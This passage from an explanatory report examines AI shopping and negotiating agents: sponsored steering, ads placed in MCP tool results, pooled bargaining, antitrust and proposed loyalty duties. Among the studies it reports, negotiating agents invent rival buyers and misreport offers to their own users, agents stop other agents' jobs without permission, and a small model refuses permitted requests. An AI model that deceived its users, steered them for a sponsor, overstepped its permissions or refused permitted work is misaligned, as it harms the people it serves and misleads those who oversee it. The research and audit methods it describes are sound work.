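Asking for a table nearly eliminated the effect. It worked least well on IBM's small Granite model, which still recommended the sponsored flight 8 percent of the time. This result depends little on the choice of classifier.

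But the instruction also tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. A user who already knows that price should decide needs little advice, while someone choosing a laptop or an insurance policy often can't state the right rule in advance. The model also had both flights to compare. If an operator removed the cheaper flight from the list, a neutral table would contain only the expensive one, just as a GPO's contracts leave out the bids it rejected.

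Maier and colleagues argue that the request would not protect people from harmful loans, because someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers. They did not test this claim. The request worked on flights, but it is not known whether a similar one would work on loans.

### Influence through questions and persuasion

A sponsor can also influence the advice before the agent compares any products. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one model asked the user a single question and another recommended a product based on the answer. Only the first model knew which product was the sponsor's.

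Suppose headphones A have better sound, headphones B are more comfortable, and their batteries last equally long. A questioner working for B's maker asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully answers comfort, and the second model recommends B. But the user may care three times as much about sound as about comfort, and the questioner never asked about sound.

When the first model was explicitly told to ask questions like this, the sponsor's product was recommended in 70 percent of 40 test cases, up from 40 percent after neutral questions. The simulated user ended up with a worse product in 12 cases and a better one in none. Another model checked a sample of 20 recommendations and found all of them consistent with the user's answers. An inspector who checks only the final recommendation could therefore miss the bias, although a separate check of the questions did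 catch it.

A milder instruction told the model that the platform would benefit from the sponsor's product but asked it to remain helpful. This changed no choices. Li used GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than those in the flight experiments. The result could mean that newer models resist mild commercial pressure better, but the task was also different. The test was small, and Li invented the users' preferences. Perplexity, an AI search company, sold sponsored follow-up questions for a time but reportedly phased them out, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

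Biased advice costs users money only if they follow it. In the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book from a selection in which a randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of people chose a sponsored book, not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When the chatbot promoted those books, 55.5 percent chose one, even though the books were labeled "Sponsored" and people knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products.

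People could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Li points out that, by this measure, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot did not value their books significantly less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can redirect sales despite a label, but weaker evidence that it left buyers worse off.

### Ads in the material that agents read

An agent that shops for a user usually gets its information from other companies. Many agents call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model, for example, request a product search and read the results. The company that runs the service can put ads in those results without the agent's operator knowing.

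In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues searched 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers for such ads. They found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57 percent), and 226 of those returned ads in response to test queries. Ads are still rare as a share of servers, but this doesn't show how often agents encounter them, because a busy shopping service and an abandoned hobby project each count as one server. The search also left out about 160,000 servers that require a login.

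Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label. Pouryousef and colleagues also looked for four other kinds of disclosure, such as the advertiser's name and the reason the ad appeared, and 42.2 percent of the ads had none of the five. About 65 percent of the links hid their destination until an agent opened them. Many services chose different ads when a query showed intent to buy, but they did not disclose more.

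Most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues could trace to a server's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys. These links give the operator a reason to list merchants that pay well, but they may not change the results, because the operator can attach them to products it would have listed anyway. Only nine servers had sponsored items that their operators had clearly added themselves. The study measured what real services send, so it does not show what any agent did with the ads.

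*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI agents in simulated shops and found that they were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag and much more likely to choose one with an "Overall Pick" tag. Sellers could still pay to influence such agents if a shop sold its "Overall Pick" endorsement.

Pouryousef and colleagues cite an experiment by Wadi and Ma in which the penalty for a "Sponsored" label weakened when the instructions said the agent worked for a booking platform. The same model may therefore penalize ads more when it shops for a person than when it works for the platform.

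Placing a product near the top of search results can lead an AI agent to buy it over a better one, even when it is labeled as sponsored. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop that put labeled sponsored products near the top of the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, bought the best product every time without the sponsored slots and 63.3 percent of the time with them. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. The agent may well have counted the label against the product and still bought it because it came near the top.

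If labels do reduce sales, services that label products honestly lose revenue. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100 agents buy a product without a label, only 10 buy it with one, and the service earns $5 per sale. Labeling the product then costs the service $50 per 100 agents. This loss may help explain why so few of the ads carried labels, though carelessness would also explain it.

### Training that rewards revenue

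A company could also make a model favor paying sellers without instructing it to. Companies train models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting them toward the answers that score well. Suppose a company scores each answer for usefulness and adds 0.3 points for every dollar the answer earns. An answer that scores 7.5 for usefulness and earns $2 would total 8.1, beating a more useful answer that scores 8 and earns nothing. With enough training on these scores, the model would tend to recommend products that earn the company money, and nothing in its instructions would show this. A company could do this by accident, for example by rewarding answers that lead users to click or buy.

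Direct public evidence that a company has trained an assistant this way is hard to find. Wu and colleagues influenced their models only through instructions and left training for later research. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users have no access to training data and so cannot check whether a company has adjusted the answers to favor a product. This is a good reason for concern, but not evidence that any company has done so.

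The closest evidence is about companies' own products. *The Quiet Bundling* reports tests in which coding agents wrote software that needed to call an AI model. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's tools more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the rival's tools were better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. No seller paid for these choices, and the tests don't establish why the agents made them. Each company may have trained its model to prefer the company's tools, or the model may have seen more examples of them.

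Outsiders could look for an effect without seeing the training data, much as the sudden shift in sales around Britain's ban revealed the influence of commissions. ChatGPT's ads reached the United States before other countries. Researchers could have asked ChatGPT the same shopping questions in several countries, before and after the ads arrived, and checked whether the American answers shifted toward advertisers. This comparison could detect a change caused by either instructions or training, but not a bias that the company introduced everywhere at once.

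### Who gains when the free plan carries ads

Free users may accept some bias in return for a service they could not otherwise afford. Ji and colleagues study this trade-off in a mathematical model of a monopoly AI provider, without using user data.

The company offers several plans, each with a quality *q* (higher quality can mean a better AI model or more messages), an advertising intensity α between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Ads earn more on a better service, but they make the service less useful, for example by biasing recommendations or by making users reluctant to share information. Users differ in how much they value quality, written θ. The company can't observe each user's θ, so users choose whichever plan suits them best.

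Consider first a company that relies only on subscriptions. If it improves the plan meant for users with value θ, it can charge them more. But the better plan also tempts users who value quality more highly and now pay for a more expensive plan, so the company must lower their prices to keep them there. The net gain from an extra unit of quality, before computing costs, is

*v*(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ)

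where *F*(θ) is the share of users who value quality at less than θ, and *f*(θ) is the density of users at that value.

If users' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula becomes 2θ − 1. A user at 0.3 would pay 0.3 for another unit of quality, but providing it would cost the company 0.7 in lower prices for others. The company would lose 0.4, so it offers this user nothing useful, and the same is true for everyone below 0.5. If the extra unit also brought in more than 0.4 in ad revenue, serving the user at 0.3 would be profitable, ignoring computing costs and the usefulness that ads destroy. Advertising could therefore give some users a useful free or cheap service that subscriptions alone would not.

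Ads on a cheaper plan can also let the company charge more for the ad-free plan. Suppose, for example, that a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and a middle plan at $18, and the middle plan costs $8. The middle plan would leave the subscriber $10 better off, so the company can charge at most $20 for the ad-free plan. If ads reduce the value of the middle plan to $14, that gain falls to $6, and the company can charge $24 for the ad-free plan. In the model, some users on the plans with the most ads are better off than they would be if the company relied on subscriptions alone, while users on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans are worse off.

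Ji and colleagues find that, under some market conditions, users as a group do best with a moderate limit on advertising. A limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, so the company has to offer premium users a better deal. A complete ban would remove the revenue that pays for the cheapest service.

Cheaper computing makes quality less expensive to provide, so the company improves the service and may show fewer ads on the middle plans. Its total advertising revenue can still rise, because ads on a better service are worth more.

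The model probably overstates what ads have done for free users so far. It compares an ad-supported service with a world in which the people who value AI least get nothing, but ChatGPT had a free plan for years before it had ads. Someone who used that plan without ads in January 2026 and with ads in March gained only if the ad revenue paid for a better model or more messages than the plan would otherwise have offered. A company with rivals also can't raise its premium price as freely as a monopolist can.

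## What changes when one AI system bargains for millions of users?

An AI system can serve many shoppers without bargaining for them as a group. Suppose 100,000 users of an assistant each want $100 headphones. If the assistant serves them one at a time, it compares shops for each user and may find a pair for $95. If it pools their demand, it invites two makers to bid for all 100,000 orders, and the price may fall to $85 because the losing maker gets none of them. Only the pooling assistant does what a GPO does. But an assistant that serves users separately can also move a market with its biases, because it makes the same decision 100,000 times.

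### What exists in 2026

Services that act for one user at a time are already common. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which fills carts and makes routine purchases, and Meta's Muse, which can buy products once the user approves. Pine AI phones companies to negotiate bills and cancel subscriptions, according to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026). Most of these agents still have narrow tasks. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that early shopping agents typically ask the user to confirm an action.

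*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Although the scale is large, these agents bargain for a single buyer.

It still seems rare for an AI agent to combine its users' demand into one negotiated deal, and public evidence of this is hard to find. The closest example is a GPO that uses AI, where the hospitals had already pooled their demand. Healthcare Business Today's *How GPOs are Reshaping Hospital Supply Chains Using AI* describes how GPOs can use AI to compare prices, anticipate shortages and suggest substitutes, and adds that some may be ready to use it to draft and negotiate contracts. The article draws on the GPO ethics initiative's own annual report and mostly describes what AI can do rather than what it has saved hospitals.

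Agranat and Gal (2025) argue in *Fueling Concentration* that an agent gains bargaining power even if every user gives it separate instructions, because a retailer that refuses its terms could lose all of those users. An agent that buys flashlights for some people and tomatoes for others could use both groups' business to negotiate with Target, which sells both. Better terms would attract more users, which would give the agent still more power, until a few agents dominated the market.

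An agent's threat to send users elsewhere works only if it would do so even when Target has the best offer for them. An agent that always picks the best product for each user can't make that threat, just as a buying group gains little if it can't commit to one seller. GAO's pilot study of hospital GPOs also suggests that size helps less than Agranat and Gal expect, since the large GPOs in the study did not consistently get better prices than smaller ones.

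An agent could commit to a bargaining position without signing a contract. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a model in which an AI system deliberately biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. For example, it might refuse to recommend a $100 product until the seller cuts the price to $80. Users gain if the seller agrees, but if the seller refuses, a user who was willing to pay $100 goes without the product.

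### One error, many purchases

When people shop for themselves, many of their mistakes cancel out. Hadfield and Koh explain that AI agents' mistakes would not distort market prices if each buyer were small and the mistakes were independent and averaged zero. But agents that run on the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

Suppose 10,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of choosing the worse of two kettles. If their mistakes are independent, about 1,000 of them buy the worse kettle. If one agent with the same chance of error chooses for all of them, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody buys it and a 10 percent chance that all 10,000 do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the maker of the better kettle now risks losing every sale.

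*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far AI models share errors when they make forecasts. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ, the agents are worth about

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. For agents on the same model, ρ was 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By this formula, a million would be worth only about 1.5. With models from different families, the correlation fell to 0.40, and ten agents were worth 2.2. Human forecasters would also tend to miss the same hard questions, so not all of the correlation comes from sharing a model.

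When many shoppers use the same AI model, a change of model could shift a seller's sales. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, three models chose among the same eight products. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 percent of the time. If 100,000 people bought watches through Claude and then switched to either of the other models, Fitbit could lose about 20,000 sales even though no shopper's tastes had changed. Some brands of stapler were never picked. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row.

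These models date from 2025 and were told that the shopper had no particular requirements. Real users have budgets and tastes, which would spread their purchases over more products. But telling a model to ignore where products appeared on the page did not significantly reduce its bias.

Speed can matter even more than position. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' assistants dealt with businesses' agents. Every model strongly favored the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. If most customers used such assistants, a business would gain more by spending money on faster replies than on a better product.

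A market can correct some of the bias that agents share. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents made extremely similar choices on the first day. Whether they kept doing so depended on the market's rules, because prices, ratings and spare capacity responded to their choices. When a popular truck fills up, later customers have to choose another, but a shared bias toward a streaming subscription could last much longer because subscriptions never sell out.

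A GPO can also send thousands of hospitals to the wrong supplier, but its members know that it has awarded a contract and can argue about the award. When an AI system gives many users the same recommendation separately, they may never learn that others received it too.

### How sellers and platforms can exploit the same bias

A bias in an AI agent becomes more valuable to sellers as more people use the agent. Suppose a seller spends $50,000 to discover which wording makes an agent prefer its product, and the new wording earns it an extra ten cents per user. The seller profits if the agent has more than 500,000 users. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a single round of changes to a product's description significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the tests.

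Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, studies what happens when the shopping platform exploits the bias too. The platform decides the order of products and may sell the best positions. Sellers write the descriptions and bid for those positions. The agent then scores each product *i* as

*U*<sub>i</sub> = α × *q*<sub>i</sub> − β × *p*<sub>i</sub> + *B*<sub>i</sub>

where *q*<sub>i</sub> is quality, *p*<sub>i</sub> is price, and α and β are the weights the agent gives them. *B*<sub>i</sub> is the total effect of its biases, such as a preference for products near the top of the page. The higher a product's score, the more likely the agent is to buy it.

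Affonso simulated one platform, six sellers and one agent. Without communicating, the platform and the sellers learned by trial and error which actions earned them the most. Consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price, changed as follows.

| Who learned to exploit the agent | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
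| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learned, consumers lost more than twice the 17.4 percent that the two separate effects add up to, because each side made the other's tactics more profitable. When the platform ranked products by quality, persuasive wording helped good products, because the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. When the platform sold the top positions, a weak product could buy a place where the agent's bias and the persuasive wording had the most effect. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

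Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the platform and the sellers profit together without agreeing to anything. Nobody pays the agent or its operator, so a rule against kickbacks would not stop it.

The 37 percent figure is not a forecast, because the simulated agent was a formula fitted to the biases of earlier models and was compared with an ideal platform that ranks purely by quality. The agent also never changed, whereas a real operator could test for the bias and train the model to avoid it. But the most important factor, a preference for products near the top, had not disappeared from newer models. In the simulated shop described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol often bought worse products in sponsored slots near the top.

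Affonso also describes the platform's choice as a switch. Sellers' tactics helped consumers when the sellers' payments had a weight of two-thirds or less in the ranking, but reduced consumer surplus by 69 percent when payments alone set the ranking. Affonso tested no weight in between, so it is unclear how much quality has to count before the tactics become harmless.

### One company on both sides

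As sellers adopt AI agents too, one company's model may negotiate for both sides. Liang and Xu tested this with 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from three companies. A buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity and total payment for a supply contract, and the buyer knew more about likely demand.

When the same company's models played both buyer and seller, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40 percent with OpenAI, 50 percent with Google and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. At those averages, the buyer in a contract that created $100,000 of value would get $40,000 if both sides used OpenAI and $70,000 if both used Qwen. Nobody had told the models to favor either side. Across Qwen's models, the buyer's share ranged from 53 to 91 percent.

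The operator's instructions mattered more than the brand. Liang and Xu told each agent how costly delay was for each side, and this setting accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in the split. An operator that ran both agents could therefore shift money from buyers to sellers by changing this setting, and neither client could tell from the contract. The experiment provides no evidence that any company does this.

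A company that earns a fee on each completed sale would also want its two agents to agree, even on a bad deal. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of the negotiations. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, middling models did so 0.6 percent of the time, and the strongest never did. A company that looked only at completed sales would count those losing contracts as successes.

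### When some users have a better agent

An operator can also serve some users better than others by giving them a stronger model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much this matters in trades of real goods. In December 2025, 69 company employees, each with $100 to spend, told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on an office messaging system without consulting the employees again.

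Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50 percent chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One all-Opus run was real, and its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, led to actual exchanges.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku as both seller and buyer. Across items that sold in at least two runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

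People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, barely noticed their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Hospitals may likewise fail to notice worse deals, so their satisfaction with their GPOs is weak evidence that the GPOs bargain well for them.

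The participants were volunteers from a single company, which also profits if customers pay for its stronger models. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large gaps between models in the deals they got for consumers. However, a stronger model does not always win against another company's model. Liang and Xu found that Qwen's most advanced model was the weakest seller when it faced buyer models made by other companies.

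A user with a weak agent can't easily make up for it with better instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), had employees trade books through Claude agents and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

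Project Swap also shows that an agent may know little about the person it represents. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking of two books matched the person's 61 percent of the time. Random guessing would match half the time, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly.

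### What a user's involvement changes

An agent with millions of users usually works without any of them watching, so it matters whether it behaves differently when a user takes part. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models for *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. In some, an agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult the user, played by another AI model, and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

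Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents without one. This gain depended on what the user contributed, not just on the user's presence. It disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was 7 percent when the user took part in the opening conversation and then sent only stock replies.

The agents also behaved worse with a user present. Misconduct toward the other side, such as inventing a rival buyer, roughly doubled. In 14.3 percent of games, agents misled or wrongly pressured their own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Some increase in misconduct was inevitable, because an agent can't mislead a user who isn't there. But misconduct toward the other side increased even when the user sent only stock replies, and it did not help the agents get better deals.

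Only one side had a user in these tests. When two parties haggle over a price, one gains what the other loses, so the advantage might vanish if both sides had a user. The gain was close to zero in two games where both parties could benefit by trading items they valued differently. An agent bargaining for a million users could not consult them all before each offer, and many would want different things. It would probably have to ask a small sample or rely on written preferences.

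### Why one shared agent may do better

Separate agents can also hinder each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents that each served one person. Across 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, the shared agent produced better results for the group in every setting. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with the team's agents able to message each other.

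| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments | Patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, people placed a group food order or booked lodging together, and one of them had a special request. The shared agent met that request about twice as often. This situation can already arise outside the study. Paliskara and colleagues note that DoorDash now lets several people's agents add food to one group cart.

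Many separate agents did nothing when they had to share the computing budget. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank each other's jobs without permission instead. A shared agent could see every request and decide which mattered most.

These results support sharing an agent when people compete for something scarce. They are weaker evidence about buying, because no outside seller was trying to charge the group more or win the agent's favor. The largest groups had only a few dozen people, and the shared agent had no financial reason to favor any of them. Better instructions also helped the separate agents a great deal. In the clinic, they raised Opus 5's success rate to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the shared agent, which did not have the extra instructions.

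Pooling may be more valuable where each person has almost no bargaining power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain together with AI companies over the use of their work. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price toward zero, and producers have little reason to create more. A company that trains a model on millions of articles can easily do without one journalist's work, but not most journalists' work.

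In the proposal, trusted organizations would negotiate payment, limits on use and reporting requirements on behalf of large groups. Ordinary users could pool the records of their conversations with AI systems in the same way. The organizations, rather than AI systems, would bargain with the AI companies. The proposal is untested, and it would create new agents that AI companies might try to capture, for example by offering to fund them.

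Vincent and colleagues want governments to create or clarify an antitrust safe harbor for these groups. Congress's 1986 exception for GPOs shows the risk, because it protected the payments that gave the agents a conflict of interest. A safe harbor for joint bargaining need not protect AI companies' payments to the groups' negotiators.

### How antitrust law may treat pooled buying

An AI provider that pooled its users' purchases would raise antitrust questions about its own power and about whether its users had agreed to act together. Courts have had little chance to answer either question.

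Laws against monopolies usually apply only to firms with a large market share. Agranat and Gal imagine an agent that represents 25 percent of a retailer's customers. That share is below the usual threshold, but the retailer might accept the agent's terms rather than lose a quarter of its sales. The agent's power is even harder to measure if it represents 20 percent of flashlight buyers, 15 percent of tomato buyers and 10 percent of mug buyers. Even a provider with a monopoly might legally press sellers for low prices, as long as it did not shut out rival agents. American hospitals once had an antitrust safety zone for joint purchasing that depended partly on market share, but federal agencies withdrew it in 2023.

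The second question comes from cases about sellers. In what antitrust lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors coordinate through a common partner. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that users of a pricing service can fix prices without agreeing with each other on a price, if each agrees with the service to charge what it recommends. Such claims were central to the litigation over RealPage, whose software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents.

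Most shoppers who use the same AI agent would not know that it was pooling their orders, and Agranat and Gal think it would be wrong to condemn them for choosing the most effective service. Households also do not compete to sell groceries or headphones, so buying together gives them no opportunity to raise prices for customers of their own. Sellers could still complain that the agent had forced prices below the competitive level.

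Rival businesses that bought through one agent would face more legal risk. The law firm Steptoe draws several questions from *Gibson*, a Ninth Circuit ruling, including whether a company knew that its competitors used the same AI tool and whether it discussed those competitors with the vendor in a way that implied more users would bring more power. A provider that advertised its pooled bargaining power to rival supermarkets might therefore create evidence against them. Steptoe also stresses that using the same tool is not always illegal.

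The law firm Linklaters writes that European antitrust rules apply to decisions whether a person or an AI agent makes them. It adds that an agent could break rules on dominant firms or digital markets by systematically favoring its owner's other services, and that regulators could require platforms' agents to act neutrally.

Agranat and Gal want regulators to act before a few agents dominate, perhaps by limiting how much buying power one agent may combine. They acknowledge that such a limit could be hard to enforce without losing the agent's benefits. The economist Joseph Harrington objects to punishing an agent that grows by serving its users well. Pooled buying can also help consumers resist a dominant seller, as Gal argued in earlier work.

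Whether consumers benefit depends on who keeps the savings. Suppose the agent in the headphone example gets the pooled price of $85 and charges its users $94. Each user saves $1 compared with the $95 they would pay if the agent served them one at a time, and the agent's provider keeps the other $9. This would not necessarily violate antitrust law, because nobody pays more than before.

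## What safeguards would suit AI agents that bargain for many users?

Agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf, is stricter than antitrust law about an agent that keeps most of its clients' savings. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that loyalty requires all the benefits of an agent's actions to go to the client. A human agent who quietly kept $9 of a client's $10 saving would therefore usually have to hand over the $9. AI providers probably don't owe their users the same duty, and most of the safeguards that would protect users in its place are still proposals.

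### The law in 2026

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), explains why agency law doesn't automatically cover shopping agents. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the software cannot owe a duty. Courts are also unlikely to impose one on the developer, because an agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly.

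A provider could still promise loyalty in its contract. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no such promise. The terms generally left the risk of relying on the AI with the user, and paying for a better plan didn't change that.

American consumer law offers some protection. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines require endorsers to disclose connections that might affect their credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should, in theory, apply to AI agents. But the FTC cases on AI that they describe were about exaggerated marketing, not hidden commissions.

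Members of Congress proposed several new rules in 2026:

- The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, would let people choose an outside agent to act for them on large online platforms. It would also impose duties of loyalty and care on those agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee.
- The AI Advertising Disclosure Act, which Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in August, would make assistants disclose payments that influence their answers. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026).
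- The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would forbid companies to use people's chat logs to choose or tailor ads.

Other bills protect only minors. The bipartisan CHATBOT Act, for example, would ban targeting ads at them, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

The EU's AI Act puts few obligations on most consumer chatbots, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act before the end of 2026 (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026*, 2026). The act is meant to cover manipulative design and unfair personalization, which might include some steering by AI agents.

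The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has written model rules that legislators could adopt. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes articles on suppliers' conflicts of interest and on when an assistant's unexpected actions bind the consumer. Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, praised the project but warned that some of the rules may be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

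### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would bar a provider from letting its agent choose a worse deal for the user because that deal pays the provider more. Ordinary product liability doesn't cover this failure because, as the law firm ZwillGen puts it, a safe and functional product "is not necessarily a loyal one".

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on the companies that develop and run an agent. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users. They would need consent to use the data for anything besides the task, and approval before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply first in fields such as finance and health care, where human professionals already owe a similar duty.

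Warner's bill would also cover online shopping, and users could not waive the duty. The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It defines a custodial user agent as software, but a seller's commission benefits the company that runs it. A court might well apply the rule to the company, since the draft also forbids foreseeable harm to users, but naming the company in the rule would be safer.

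The draft would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so steering that cost a million users one dollar each could bring a large fine. Few of those users would sue, because people rarely notice steering and each loses little from it.

Providers may object that they cannot guarantee the loyalty of a system they don't fully understand. Owens and Law (2026) reply in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that this would be an argument against deploying such agents, not against regulating them. The reply is convincing for an agent that invests someone's savings, but less so for one that buys kettles, since an imperfect agent may still do better than a hurried shopper. A narrower duty to keep sellers' payments from influencing the agent's choice would avoid much of the problem, because a provider can promise that without promising the best kettle every time.

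Greenwood tested whether a model would follow written duties of this kind. GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model, was given a contract that spelled out the duties, and a second model judged that it met the standard in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. In some of the failures, GPT-4o mini was too cautious and refused requests it had permission to carry out. Only two of the 40 scenarios tested whether a seller's payment influenced the agent. It passed both, but two successes are weak evidence of how it would behave over thousands of purchases.

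Consumer groups hope that competition will encourage such promises. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a project with Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, to build agents that act in the consumer's interest. Consumer Reports has also discussed a voluntary fiduciary pledge (*A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*). Contracts may be slower to change. Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports' own user agreement disclaims any fiduciary relationship.

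### A record of offers and payments

A duty is hard to enforce without evidence, and the members of a GPO seldom see the bids it rejected. An AI agent can save every offer automatically. For example, it might receive an offer of headphones for $95 with no commission and an equally good pair for $107 with a $5 commission to the provider, and buy the second. A useful record would contain both offers, the commission, the agent's instructions and the model version.

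Warner's draft would require real-time records of an agent's actions and let users request those records. It doesn't expressly mention rejected offers or payments. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a current registry of every commercial deal that influences an assistant's answers. The registry would be internal, so an outside auditor would have no automatic right to read it. An auditor would need both sets of records and the rejected offers.

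Opening these records to everyone would be risky. A shopping history can reveal an illness or a debt, and sellers who can see each other's bids can collude more easily. Limiting access to independent auditors would avoid most of this danger.

Warner's draft would let the FTC recognize private certifiers, and a provider they approved would be presumed to have met its duties. The draft bars a certifier from getting most of its revenue from any one provider or platform, but a certifier could still get a third from each of three AI companies and so depend entirely on the firms it inspects, much as the hospital GPOs' ethics body depends on the GPOs.

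### Changing only the commission

Records of an agent's choices don't show what it would have chosen without the payment. With a human agent, that is very hard to find out. It took a change in the law to show how far commissions had influenced British financial advisers. An AI agent can be given the same request again without the payment, and with no memory of the first attempt.

An auditor could test the headphone agent as follows:

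1. Collect 1,000 shopping requests, and fix the products, prices and page order for each.
2. Run each request twice. In one run, the seller of the $107 headphones pays the provider a $5 commission, and the agent gets whatever instructions the provider normally gives in that case. In the other run, nobody pays. Nothing else changes.
3. Record which headphones the agent buys.

Suppose the agent picks the paying seller 460 times with the commission and 400 times without it. Language models often vary their answers to the same request, so the auditor has to check whether chance could explain the gap. The pairs might divide like this:

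| | Picks that seller without the commission | Picks another seller without the commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks that seller with the commission** | 310 | 150 |
| **Picks another seller with the commission** | 90 | 450 |

In 760 pairs the choice stayed the same. In the other 240, the agent switched toward the paying seller 150 times and away from it 90 times. If the commission had no effect, each switch would be like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 120 in each direction. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, measures the imbalance:

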